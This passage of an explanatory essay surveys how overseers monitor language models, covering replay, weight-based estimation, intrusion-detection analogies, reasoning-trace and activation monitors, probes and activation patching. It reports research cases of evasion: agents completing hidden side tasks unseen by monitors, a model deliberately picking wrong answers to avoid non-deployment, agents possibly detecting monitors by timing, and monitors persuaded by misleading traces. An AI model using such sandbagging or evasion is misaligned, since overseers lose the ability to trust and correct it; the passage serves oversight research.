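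A replay that processes the whole text in one pass can also round differently from the original run, even on an idle server. The original model produced its tokens one at a time and stored results from earlier positions, and software may add up stored and new results separately. Thinking Machines Lab had to remove this difference as well.

One of its experiments comes close to testing replay across two programs. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own answers. Typically, one program generates the answers and another recomputes the probability of each token to update the weights. The two programs' probabilities normally differ slightly. The researchers measured this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. In one ordinary training run, it stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes. After they matched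 the arithmetic in both programs, it was 0 throughout. The model was fairly small and the set-up was controlled, but the result shows that separate programs can match exactly.

How exactly a monitor must reproduce the original run depends on what was logged. If the log contains the sampled tokens, the replay follows the original text even if the rounding differs. Its activations may differ in their last digits, but this would rarely push a probe's score across a threshold. If the log contains only the prompt and the seed, a rounding difference can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, and from then on the copy's activations come from a different text. In the Feynman test, the most common answer made up only 7.8 per cent of the total, so two runs chosen at random would have matched to the end less than 8 per cent of the time. Tokens take up little space, so developers have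 good reason to log them.

### Whether a replay observes the original run

Logging the tokens also lets the original model influence the monitor, because the original's activations affect which tokens it produces and the copy takes those tokens in. This channel is narrow, carrying no more than about 17 bits per token. The copy has no effect on the original, so the arrangement can satisfy one-way isolation until someone acts on the result.

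Suppose the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and during the original run someone replaces the "spider" pattern with "ant". The model answers 6, and the log records it. Nobody has tampered with the copy, so its middle layers contain "spider". The copy gives a high probability to 8 and a low one to 6, and then receives a 6 from the log. A monitor that compares the logged tokens with the copy's probabilities could notice that something had gone wrong. But if it only read the copy's middle layers, it would report "spider" when the original had "ant".

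Now suppose the intruder had swapped in "scorpion". Scorpions also have eight legs, so the original would presumably still have answered 8. The log would look normal and the copy would contain "spider", so the replay would not reveal the change. A change to the original's internal state affects the replay only if it also changes something in the log, such as a token.

A copy that has only the weights, the prompt and the seed is fully isolated from the original run, because nothing passes from the original to the copy. The two runs match because they have a common cause, like the picture and the hallucination in Lewis's Screen. Ay calls this kind of match a ghost channel. The copy could even run first, just as the friend in Goldman's example knew on Sunday about a trip that took place on Monday. But the copy would contain "spider" and answer 8 whatever the intruder did to the original. An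 overseer could discover the tampering by comparing the two answers, but then the original would have affected what she learned, so the isolation would no longer be full.

Full isolation is even harder to maintain for an AI agent. An agent's activations determine what it searches for, so they also affect the log of search results. A copy that ran its own searches instead of using the log might get different results, and if it could send emails, it might repeat ones the original had already sent.

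The two runs can also differ without tampering. A hardware fault might change a number in the original machine's memory, or that machine might have loaded outdated weights. In either case, the copy would still compute what the original should have computed. A replay is therefore evidence of what the internal states should have been, which is what they were if the original machine worked properly. If it did, and an overseer has good reason to think so, she can know what the states were. She still has not observed them, because no signal from the states themselves reached her and she received, at most, the tokens they led to.

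Someone might object that this distinction doesn't matter, because activations are the results of a calculation, and the calculation is the same wherever it takes place. On this view, a monitor doesn't need to read the running model, just as a person who has read a library's copy of a novel doesn't need to read yours to know what happens in it.

When an overseer wants to know how a model responds to a certain prompt, studying a copy is a way of studying the model, and she can carry out interventions on the copy that she would not risk on the original. But the copy cannot show her whether a particular machine did what it was supposed to do, because a fault in that machine would not appear in the copy.

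The overseer could regain some of this assurance with a checksum, a short number computed from a much longer list. The original machine could record a checksum of a few bytes for each token's activations, and the copy could compute its own. If the two matched, all 131,000 or so numbers per token would almost certainly match too, and the overseer could read them from the copy. But changing a single digit produces a completely different checksum, so this would work only if both machines' calculations gave exactly the same results. It would also need a small tap on the running model, which would restore the direct causal path that replay had removed.

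### Estimates from the weights alone

A replay covers only inputs that somebody has chosen or recorded. The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI alignment, is trying to work out how a network behaves across a range of inputs by analysing its weights, without running it on those inputs. The result is an estimate of an average or a probability. A monitor cannot use it to find the activations on a particular prompt, but an overseer might use it to detect rare behaviour that no test had triggered. The Center doubts that testing alone will be enough for highly intelligent systems, which may recognise the tests.

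Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. MLPs are simple networks in which each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and then, in the standard version, replaces negative results with zero. They resemble a stack of a language model's feedforward blocks without attention. The task was to estimate a network's average output over random inputs when its weights were also random, as they are before training. Each input number was drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1.

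Wu and colleagues tracked how the activations at each layer are distributed, instead of running many random inputs through the network and averaging the results. For example, suppose a unit computes 3a + 4b and replaces negative results with zero, where a and b are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum 3a + 4b has a mean of 0 and a variance of 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. When the negative values of a normal distribution with mean 0 are replaced with zero, the average becomes the standard deviation divided by √(2π). We can therefore calculate the unit's average output as 5/√(2π), or about 2.0, without trying any values of a or b.

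The next layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow a normal distribution. But each of its units adds up many inputs, and such sums tend to be close to normal when the layer is wide. The method starts from this approximation and corrects it with quantities called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution, and tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. The method updates the cumulants it tracks at each layer until it reaches the output.

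Wu and colleagues proved that the best version needs less computation than sampling to reach a given accuracy, by a factor that grows in proportion to the width of the network. The proof covers networks of fixed depth, and it requires that the target error is small enough and that the step after each matrix multiplication is a polynomial, rather than the usual replacement of negative numbers with zero. In experiments on standard networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their best algorithms outperformed sampling across a very wide range of computing budgets, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the computation. They often took longer to run, however, because nobody had optimised them for the hardware.

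The advantage was larger for rare events. Running N random inputs is almost useless for estimating the probability of an event much rarer than one in N. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its method, using a similar amount of computation, sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than one in N with an error of less than 30 per cent.

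So far the method works only in a narrow range of cases. It does worse as networks get deeper, and Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center started a public contest to find better methods. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, it said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The first main phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, a ratio of 1 to 8. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries in that phase tended to be variations on sampling. To give the Center's kind of method a better chance, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units for the second phase. This lowers the ratio to 1 to 64, the same as in the experiments with four hidden layers. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

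Training is a bigger obstacle than depth. In a random network, the low-order cumulants contain most of what matters, but training can make particular high-order ones important, and the algorithm doesn't identify which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center hopes to add information that identifies them and update it at every training step, but nobody has yet shown how to do this in general. The Center's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained two-layer networks. But the Center's *AlgZoo*, which presents a set of very small trained models, says that matching sampling with an estimate from the weights would be a major breakthrough even for a model with 432 parameters, far fewer than the billions in large language models.

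Reading weights is easier when someone already knows where to look, as with the constant of 20 in the thermostat without a dial. If a language model acquired a lasting goal in training, its weights would also have to encode that goal somehow. A goal that came from a prompt would not be in the weights, so analyzing the weights alone could not reveal it.

Paul Christiano, who has returned to the Center as its executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but cannot predict that rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks explanations that would allow such predictions very likely exist, since mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising computation they have studied. He is less confident that anyone can find them with reasonable effort, and puts the chance of that below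 50 per cent. He gives the Center about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

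## What a monitor gains and risks at each degree of access

Replay shows what a model's internal states should have been, and estimates from the weights give only averages and probabilities. A monitor needs some access to a run to find out what actually happened in it. Designers of security software have long had to decide how much access to give a detector, and much of their reasoning carries over to models.

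### Isolation against visibility in intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system is software that looks for signs of a break-in on a computer. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) points out that an intruder can either evade it by disguising what he does or attack it by tampering with the detector or something it relies on. A detector that can read more of the computer's state is harder to evade, but being close enough to read that state usually also puts it within the intruder's reach.

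Most detectors at the time ran either on the host, the computer they were protecting, or on the network. Host detectors could read the computer's files, logs and running programs. They usually got this information through the operating system, so an intruder who took over the operating system could cut off or falsify it. Network detectors read only the traffic going in and out. They kept working after an intruder had taken over the host, but they had to infer what the traffic did there, and an attacker could craft traffic to make that difficult.

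Garfinkel and Rosenblum wanted a detector with the view of the first kind and the safety of the second. They ran the host's operating system inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, and put the detector outside it. A thin layer of software beneath the operating system shares out the real hardware, stops programs in the virtual machine from reaching anything outside, and can read the virtual machine's entire memory. It can also intervene when the operating system attempts certain operations. Their prototype, Livewire, detected or blocked every attack in their published results.

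One of Livewire's checks was a "lie detector". Intruders often alter the commands that list a computer's running programs to hide their own. Livewire got the list from the operating system, built a second list directly from memory, and raised an alert if the two differed. The check worked regardless of which part of the system the intruder had altered. An overseer can compare a model's reasoning trace with its activations in much the same way. Researchers did this when they decoded a model's answer from its activations before the trace showed any commitment to it.

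This design still has a conflict between isolation and visibility. The detector is safe only if the layer beneath the operating system has no serious bugs. Garfinkel and Rosenblum thought this was a reasonable hope because such layers can be small, around 30,000 lines of code in two examples they cite. But giving the detector a better view means adding code to the layer, which might introduce bugs.

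### The semantic gap

A detector with access to memory still has to interpret what it reads. For example, to check whether an intruder has altered the program that handles remote logins, the detector can get any page of memory from the layer beneath the operating system, but it must then identify which pages contain that program's code and which parts of the code are currently on disk. Security researchers call the gap between raw memory and the facts they want to know the "semantic gap".

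Livewire interpreted the contents of memory using a library that encoded how the operating system arranged its data. Garfinkel and Rosenblum adapted the library from a tool for analysing crashed Linux systems, and took the details from debugging information that came with the operating system. The library worked as long as the operating system kept to the expected arrangement. If an intruder changed it, the detector might go on checking a table that the operating system no longer used. A plain search of memory for known malicious code relies on fewer assumptions and would still work, but it finds only the code on its list.

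The gap is wider for models because nobody designed the arrangement of their activations, whereas the people who wrote the operating system chose and documented its data structures. A probe has to make up for the missing documentation using only the labelled examples it was trained on. A read-only tap copies the same numbers that the next layer uses, so the copy is very likely accurate, but its meaning is uncertain.

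### Four degrees of access

A monitor of a language model can have roughly four degrees of access. Each usually includes the ones above it.

| The monitor reads | What this adds | Path of influence it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Final outputs | What the model tells the user and does, including its calls to other programs | The model's words affect the monitor, but nothing attaches to the model |
| Reasoning traces | Plans and reasons that the answer leaves out | Much more text affects the monitor, and developers may be tempted to train on what it finds |
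| Stored activations | Intermediate results that never reach the text | Any internal state can affect the monitor, and copying uses some of the model's memory bandwidth |
| Live activations | The same readings, in time to stop a response | The monitor can affect the model by delaying or interrupting it |

A trace can give a monitor information that the output lacks. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity and told it that developers would not deploy it if it knew a lot about the subject. In one case, the model's trace showed that it had deliberately picked a wrong answer. The answer was a single letter, and it would have been the same if the model had made a mistake.

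Stored and live activations can contain the same numbers. Storing them lets an overseer use slow methods or go back to an old conversation with a new probe, but by then the model may already have done something harmful. A live monitor can act in time only if it has a path back to the model. Livewire had such a path to the virtual machine it monitored, and could suspend the machine when something suspicious happened. It could also keep the machine suspended if part of the detector crashed, which security engineers call failing closed. A monitor under one-way isolation cannot fail closed, because the model keeps running if the monitor crashes.

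A causal path from the monitor back to the monitored system can also reveal the monitor. Garfinkel and Rosenblum thought it almost impossible to hide a virtual machine from the software inside it, since some operations take noticeably longer than on real hardware. They warned that timing might also reveal the detector's activities. An AI agent that can run programs and time them might be able to detect a monitor in the same way.

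In another respect, models are easier to isolate than computers. An intruder on a computer can run code that tries to break into the layer beneath. A language model computes activations and tokens, and producing a token cannot by itself overwrite the monitor's memory. This protection weakens once an agent can run programs, because a program might reach the monitor's machine. Running the agent's programs and the monitor on separate machines would restore much of the protection.

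### How much each channel can carry

The difference in width between text and activations is enormous. Take a model with the dimensions of Llama-3 8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and 32 layers, each with a list of 4,096 numbers per token. A choice of one token carries at most

log₂ 128,256 ≈ 17 bits.

If the model stores each activation as a 16-bit number, the lists for one token take up

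32 × 4,096 × 16 = 2,097,152 bits,

or about 124,000 times as much. Even a reasoning trace of a thousand tokens can carry only about 17,000 bits, less than a hundredth of what the lists for a single token take up.

But 2.1 million bits is a raw capacity, which measures how many different messages would fit. A channel carries less information if most of those messages never occur. For example, the list that enters the first layer takes up 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, but the model gets it by looking up the current token in a table of 128,256 rows, one per token. Only 128,256 different lists can occur, so the list carries at most 17 bits, the same as the token.

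Later layers bring in information from earlier tokens, so many more lists become possible, though each still depends only on the weights and the tokens so far. For a text of a thousand tokens, the activations in all the layers take up about 2.1 billion bits, but an observer who knows the weights can learn at most about 17,000 bits from them (ignoring hardware faults and rounding differences). The real figure is lower because ordinary text is fairly predictable. Adjacent layers also overlap heavily, because each layer adds its results to the list it receives.

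An overseer who has the weights and the full context could recompute the activations by replaying the run, so if the machine worked properly, she learns nothing new by reading them. Reading them does save computation, which matters for a monitor as simple as a linear probe. The probe could not detect a harmful request from a list of tokens, but it may be able to detect one from the activations at a layer where the model has already done most of the necessary computation.

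### Measured gains from reasoning traces

METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, measured in January 2026 how much reasoning traces help a monitor. It gave agents a main task, such as finding an election result on Wikipedia, and a side task to complete without alerting a monitor. METR used six main tasks and nine side tasks. The side tasks ranged from counting the odd numbers in a short list to solving a puzzle that would take a person about two hours. The monitors were language models that were told about the main task but not the side task. For each run, they estimated the probability that the agent had been doing something else. METR set the alert threshold so that each monitor would flag 5 per cent of runs in which the agent did only the main task.

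These are the average catch rates across all the monitors, for runs in which the agent completed the side task:

| Agent | Without the trace | With the trace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

The gain was 28 percentage points for GPT-5 and 6 for Claude. METR had the full traces of GPT-5 but only summaries of Claude's, which might explain the difference. Traces may also have helped less with Claude because the monitors already caught it so often without them. The runs that METR could include also differed between the two agents, so the rows are not directly comparable. METR corrected the figures in July 2026, having first reported a gain for GPT-5 about twice as large.

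When GPT-5 was the monitor and could not see the trace, it tended to miss side tasks that the agent could do almost entirely in its reasoning. For example, an agent that counts the odd numbers in a list leaves only a number in a file. METR doubted that even a very capable monitor could be expected to spot this from the actions alone.

More access can also give a monitor more text than it can process. Transcripts with traces were sometimes too long for the older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the worst affected and could not process 23 per cent of the runs it had to review.

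Guan and colleagues at OpenAI tested a wider range of behaviour. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is about to cause harm. This depends on the monitor as well as the agent, because an informative trace in French is useless to a monitor that doesn't understand French. They score a monitor by multiplying the share of cases with the property that it flags by the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. On the same scale, METR's averages for GPT-5 would be 0.52 × 0.95 ≈ 0.49 without traces and 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 with them.

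Guan and colleagues compared monitors that saw only the actions and final answer, only the trace, or everything. Monitors that saw only the trace did clearly better than those that saw only the actions and answer, however much reasoning the agent was asked to do, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer traces also tended to be easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a model with a smaller one that reasons for longer and get similar performance and better monitorability, but this would use more compute.

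In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI says that monitoring a model's reasoning traces could be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, but worries that changes in training, data or scale could undermine this. OpenAI says it aims to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on the traces.

### Measured gains from activations

A probe can predict something accurately and still add nothing to what the output already reveals. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tried to separate a probe's accuracy from what it adds to the output. He trained probes to predict a model's loss on each token, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is close to 0 when the model was confident and right, and large when it was confident and wrong.

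On GPT-2, the rank correlation between a linear probe's scores and the loss was 0.514. (A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities put the tokens in the same order, and 0 if the orders have no tendency to agree.) But a model usually has a high loss when it is unsure what comes next, and anyone who can see its output probabilities can tell that it is unsure. So Carmichael controlled for the probability of the model's top choice and the overall size of the activations. This roughly tests whether the probe can still rank tokens on which the model was equally confident. The correlation fell to 0.289. Across 14 models, the same controls removed about 60 per cent of the correlation on average.

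Some of the remaining signal was also available in GPT-2's last layer. When Carmichael also controlled for what a small network could predict from that layer, the correlation fell to 0.140. So the middle layer contained some signal that his output-side measures missed, but much less than the first figure suggested. The right comparison depends on what else the monitor can see. A monitor that reads only the text can't see the output probabilities, so even the part of the signal that Carmichael removed would be useful to it.

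Probes found almost no signal in some models. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, so their lists have the same raw capacity of 2.1 million bits per token. But after the controls, the correlation was 0.313 for Mistral and 0.093 for Llama. Carmichael treats correlations up to 0.15 as too weak to use, because random and poorly trained probes can score about that much. Llama 3.2 3B also fell below this level, and a more complex probe did hardly any better on it than a linear one.

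He also followed two models from the Pythia family through training. In both, the signal was strong early on. In Pythia 1B it dipped and then recovered, ending at 0.246. In Pythia 1.4B it fell from 0.314 to 0.106, even though the model kept getting better at predicting text. A developer could therefore improve a model and, without seeing any drop in its performance, lose a signal that a monitor relied on.

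Carmichael's title overstates the role of architecture. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same overall shape, so their training probably accounts for much of the difference, as he recognises. Within the Pythia family, the signal disappeared only in models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer. No other Pythia model he tested had 24 layers or 16 heads per layer, so we cannot tell whether the number of layers, the number of heads or some other feature of those models was responsible.

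The practical gain was small even where the signal persisted. Carmichael counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median, and had the probe and a measure of output confidence each flag 10 per cent of tokens. On GPT-2, the errors that the probe flagged and the confidence measure missed made up 10.8 per cent of all errors, compared with 8.1 per cent if the probe had flagged tokens at random. When each flagged 20 per cent of tokens, the figures were 14.9 and 13.0 per cent. On questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods from models, the probes were close to chance at detecting confident wrong answers.

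All this concerns one property, which is closely tied to the output probabilities. Activations may add more when a monitor looks for a different property, as they did when Cunningham and colleagues paired a probe with a text classifier.

### The monitor's exposure to what it reads

One-way isolation protects the model from the monitor, but the monitor is still exposed to the model because each reading is an effect of the model on the monitor. Blocking all such effects would leave the monitor with nothing to read.

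Garfinkel and Rosenblum told designers to treat everything a detector reads from the host as "tainted". Badly formed data might overwrite part of the detector's memory, and a list that loops back on itself might keep the detector reading forever. The most exposed part of their detector, Livewire, was the library that interpreted the host's memory, so they ran it as a separate process with little power beyond reading the virtual machine. If the library hung, the rest of the detector could restart it. They also put a time limit on each check.

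Monitors vary in how much their input can change what they do. A fixed linear probe performs the same multiplications and additions whatever activations it receives, and it returns one score. A 16-bit score can take at most 65,536 values, and an on/off alert can take two. The model's state can make the score misleading, but it cannot change the probe's weights or threshold, or make the probe do anything other than return a score, as long as the surrounding software handles invalid numbers safely.

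A language model that reads a trace is open to much more influence, because the text affects nearly every step of its computation. The text might contain a plausible excuse for a suspicious action or a sentence that resembles an instruction, and language models do not reliably distinguish text to be assessed from instructions to be followed. A monitor that interprets text can also find an innocent explanation for suspicious behavior it has detected. In one of METR's tests, GPT-4o detected that an agent had run a tool for finding security weaknesses, but did not flag it because this could have been part of the assigned task. Human reviewers can be persuaded in the same way.

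Designers can limit the damage by restricting what such a monitor can do. METR's monitors wrote a review, but only the probability at the end determined whether they flagged a run. A misleading trace could make that probability wrong, but the effect could spread to other systems only if the monitor had other powers, such as running programs or sending messages.

A fixed probe detects only what someone has prepared it to detect, like a search for known malicious code, so it is not always the better choice. A language model can detect behaviour that nobody thought to list, because so much of its computation depends on what it reads. Using both kinds of monitor would make an overseer less dependent on either.

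Models can come to defeat monitors that read their internal states, so a fixed probe is not safe merely because it returns one score. Carmichael recommends using activation monitors alongside checks on the output.

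## Why interpreting a reading requires intervention, and what self-reports add

An overseer can draw the wrong conclusion about a model even when a monitor's probe correctly predicts a property from an activation, because the model may never use the information the probe detects.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines cases in which a model chose wrongly among about 50 candidate answers. In one set, a linear probe on the model's last layer still recovered the right answer 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing. The right answer was in the internal state, but it did not determine what the model wrote. An overseer who saw only the probe's reading would have expected the model to answer correctly.

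A probe can also pick up something the model has merely read. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a model check 200 pieces of code for security flaws. They then fed its reasoning back to it as input and trained probes to detect which steps the reasoning contained, such as tracing the flow of data. The probes did well, but classifiers that saw only the text did about as well. The probes' advantage over these classifiers was no greater on the model's own reasoning than on another model's analyses. Because the model had just read these steps, its activations would have contained them even if the steps had played no part in producing its answer.

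### Two features that always occur together

Suppose a model scores each message for urgency. One of its activations, a, is 1 if the message is in capitals and 0 otherwise. Another, b, is 1 if the message ends with an exclamation mark and 0 otherwise. The model computes the score as y = 2a, so b has no effect. But every recorded message has both features or neither, so a and b are always equal in the recorded data.

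A probe that reads b therefore predicts the score perfectly. So does one that reads a. In fact, every rule of the form

y = 2a + k(a − b)

fits the records, whatever the value of k, because a − b is always 0. The rules give different results only when someone changes one activation and leaves the other alone:

| k | Rule | Score when a = b = 1 | After setting a to 0 | After setting b to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
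| 0 | y = 2a | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | y = a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | y = 2b | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | y = 5a − 3b | 2 | −3 | 5 |

More recordings of the same kind would not help. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves more generally that if the recorded activations never vary in some direction, as a and b never differ here, the records are compatible with any effect of a change in that direction. Assuming that the model's output varies smoothly doesn't narrow the range, because the extra term k(a − b) is already perfectly smooth.

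Reading b predicts the scores of similar messages as well as reading a does. The difference matters when someone sends a message in capitals without an exclamation mark. The model gives it a score of 2, while the probe that reads b predicts 0. Anyone who had concluded that the model treats exclamation marks as urgent was wrong even before this message was sent.

In this example, an overseer could find the answer in the weights, which multiply a by 2 and b by 0. In a language model, an activation affects the output through many later layers, and the practical way to determine that effect is usually to change the activation and run the rest of the model.

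### Activation patching

The standard way to do this is called activation patching. It uses two inputs to which the model gives different answers:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save its activations. Suppose its score for "Paris" is 4 points higher than its score for "Rome".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of". Suppose "Rome" is now 4 points ahead, so the difference is −4.
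3. Run the second input again, but when layer 16 finishes, overwrite its list of numbers at the end of the landmark's name with the list saved from the first run.
4. Let the remaining layers compute from the altered list and measure the difference again. Suppose it is now +2.

The patch has moved the difference by 6 of a possible 8 points, or 75 per cent. A researcher can also patch in the other direction, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, to see how much of the original answer depends on that list.

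*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as a chain of equations,

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂),

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are activations and Y is the output. Patching H₂ replaces the middle equation with a fixed value and leaves the other two alone. The network has no randomness of its own, so any change in Y comes from the patch. This makes patching a direct test of counterfactual dependence.

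A change in the output is still not enough to show that the model uses the probe's direction, because almost any disturbance can change some answers. Li and colleagues removed the information along their probe's direction from the activations, and the model changed its verdict on 15 of 59 pieces of code. Removing each of five random directions instead changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. Two runs without intervention produced identical texts, so random variation did not cause the changes. The comparison suggests that the model uses the probe's direction, but only weakly, since one random direction had nearly as much effect.

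Researchers also cannot tell from a probe's weights alone which parts of the activations matter to the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this on a probe for whether a statement is true. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many patterns called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing the features that best matched the probe's direction rarely reversed the model's behaviour. When the researchers chose features by how active they were as well as how well they matched, removing them reversed the behaviour in 17.6 per cent of cases, nearly three times as often.

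### Microscopes, and tests on a copy

The philosopher Ian Hacking made a related point about microscopes in the early 1980s. A biologist who sees a structure in a cell has to consider whether the lens or the stain produced it. Hacking argued that she comes to trust the image partly because she can interfere with what she sees. For example, she can inject fluid into the cell through a fine glass needle and see the expected result. He also gave weight to agreement between microscopes that work on different physical principles.

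Physicists trust neutrino detectors even though they can't intervene on the sun's core, because they have a well-tested theory of how the sun produces neutrinos. Researchers have no comparable theory of what a language model's activations represent, so they depend more on intervention to interpret them.

Patching is monitor-to-model influence, because it overwrites numbers that the next layer is about to use. But researchers can patch a copy of the model before deployment and attach nothing but a read-only tap to the running model. Their findings should then apply to the running model if:

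- it has the same weights as the copy, so that any further training means repeating the tests;
- the tests covered the kinds of input it will receive, since a feature that drives the answers to short questions may have no effect in a long task; and
- the patched states resemble states that the model reaches on its own, because an unnatural combination of activations might set off a mechanism that is normally idle.

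The copy does not need to reproduce the running model's rounding exactly, as long as the effects of intervening are much larger than rounding differences. A monitor can therefore read the deployed model without affecting it and still rely on interpretations based on interventions on the copy.

### When patching misleads

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) sets out three assumptions behind activation patching. The components that researchers patch must account for all the routes by which the model produces the behaviour. The patch must not activate a normally dormant parallel route. And the behaviour they measure must reflect the property they care about.

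Lin and Liu's main example is a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues. Patching what looked like the right direction in a model's activations changed its behaviour as expected, but so did activating another direction at right angles to it. The expected change therefore did not show that the model normally relied on the direction the researchers had picked. Lin and Liu summarise this as "Validation is not identification". They examined ten papers that make causal claims about models, and none had a section stating its assumptions. They report the same result for a larger set of 30, but their coders worked from titles and abstracts, so that result is weak evidence about the full papers.

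Backup mechanisms can hide a cause. Suppose a unit outputs 1 if either a or b is 1, and both are 1. Setting only one of them to 0 doesn't change the output, so a researcher who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters, although setting both to 0 does change it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) argues that such interactions are probably frequent in language models, and that only a search through combinations of components is guaranteed to account for them. With just 32 components, there are about 4.3 billion combinations.

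Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the model that produces a given behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour. It is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. The result can also depend on how researchers do the analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and concludes that the evidence for circuits does not hold up when these choices change.

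### Whether the tests single out one interpretation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one interpretation of a network can pass the field's own tests. They trained networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

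At least two algorithms can compute this. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. The other checks whether the first is true without the second, then whether the second is true without the first, and accepts either result. The two algorithms have different intermediate steps, so it should be possible to find out which one a network uses.

The usual test of whether a network implements an algorithm is to change an intermediate step in the algorithm, make the matching change to the network's activations, and check whether the outputs still match. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms, and the network matched both perfectly. Each algorithm also matched several different groups of units. When the researchers looked for circuits instead, they found many that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and individual circuits had several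 valid interpretations.

Whether an algorithm matches a network depends partly on how much freedom researchers have in choosing the mapping between them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, every algorithm matches every network if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. In experiments, such mappings gave nearly perfect scores even for networks with random weights, so the scores came from the mapping rather than from anything the networks had learned. Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids this problem, but is justified only if the model represents the relevant information linearly.

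Results from small networks might not hold for full-sized language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines full-sized models from three families. It takes groups of neurons that a researcher would report as causing an answer and tests every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is more encouraging than the results from the small networks, but the test covers only alternatives within groups the researchers had already picked.

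*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that descriptions at different levels of detail can all be faithful to the same circuit, just as one can describe a calculator in terms of addition or of logic gates. But the two algorithms for "exclusive or" conflict, because they are at the same level and have different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. This seems right for a monitor, up to a point, because an overseer can use either of two interpretations that predict the same behaviour on every input the model will meet. But two interpretations could agree on every test input and disagree on a later one that matters, like the rules that fitted every message until someone left out the exclamation mark.

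### Fluent text from activations

Some monitors, called activation decoders, are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Because they have learned to write plausible text, they can fill in details that the activations don't supply. If an activation indicated only that the model was reading a contract, the decoder might write that the model was looking for a clause to hide from its user. A reader couldn't tell from the sentence's fluency whether that detail came from the activation or the decoder. Lewis's blind man had the same problem when a light meter gave him the visual experience of a detailed landscape.

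Tong and Yu call the resulting false confidence the "white-box illusion". They argue that a fluent mistake can be more dangerous than an obviously noisy reading, because the text contains no sign of the error.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares several ways to detect bad behaviour, including lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. It scores them by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the behaviour than to one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An activation decoder averaged 0.796, while a separate language model that read only the conversation averaged 0.828, so access to activations did not by itself give the decoder an advantage.

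An overseer can test how much a description depends on the activation by altering the monitor's copy, without touching the running model. If she swaps in an activation from an unrelated conversation and the decoder still describes a hidden clause, the clause came from the decoder. If the description changes, it depends on the activation, though the model may not use the information the decoder found.

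### Asking the model

A model reporting on its own states is the monitor least isolated from what it monitors. The same weights compute both the state and the report, and the question becomes part of the model's input, so asking it changes the later activations. But the report might draw on states that no one knows how to read with an outside monitor.

Models learn from human writing how people talk about their own minds, so a convincing report proves little. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

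1. **Accuracy:** the description is correct.
2. **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state it describes, so it would have been different if the state had been.
3. **Internality:** the state affects the description inside the model, not through text that the model has already written and can read back.
4. **Metacognitive representation:** the model represents the state as a state of its own before reporting it, and does not merely say a word that the state makes more likely.

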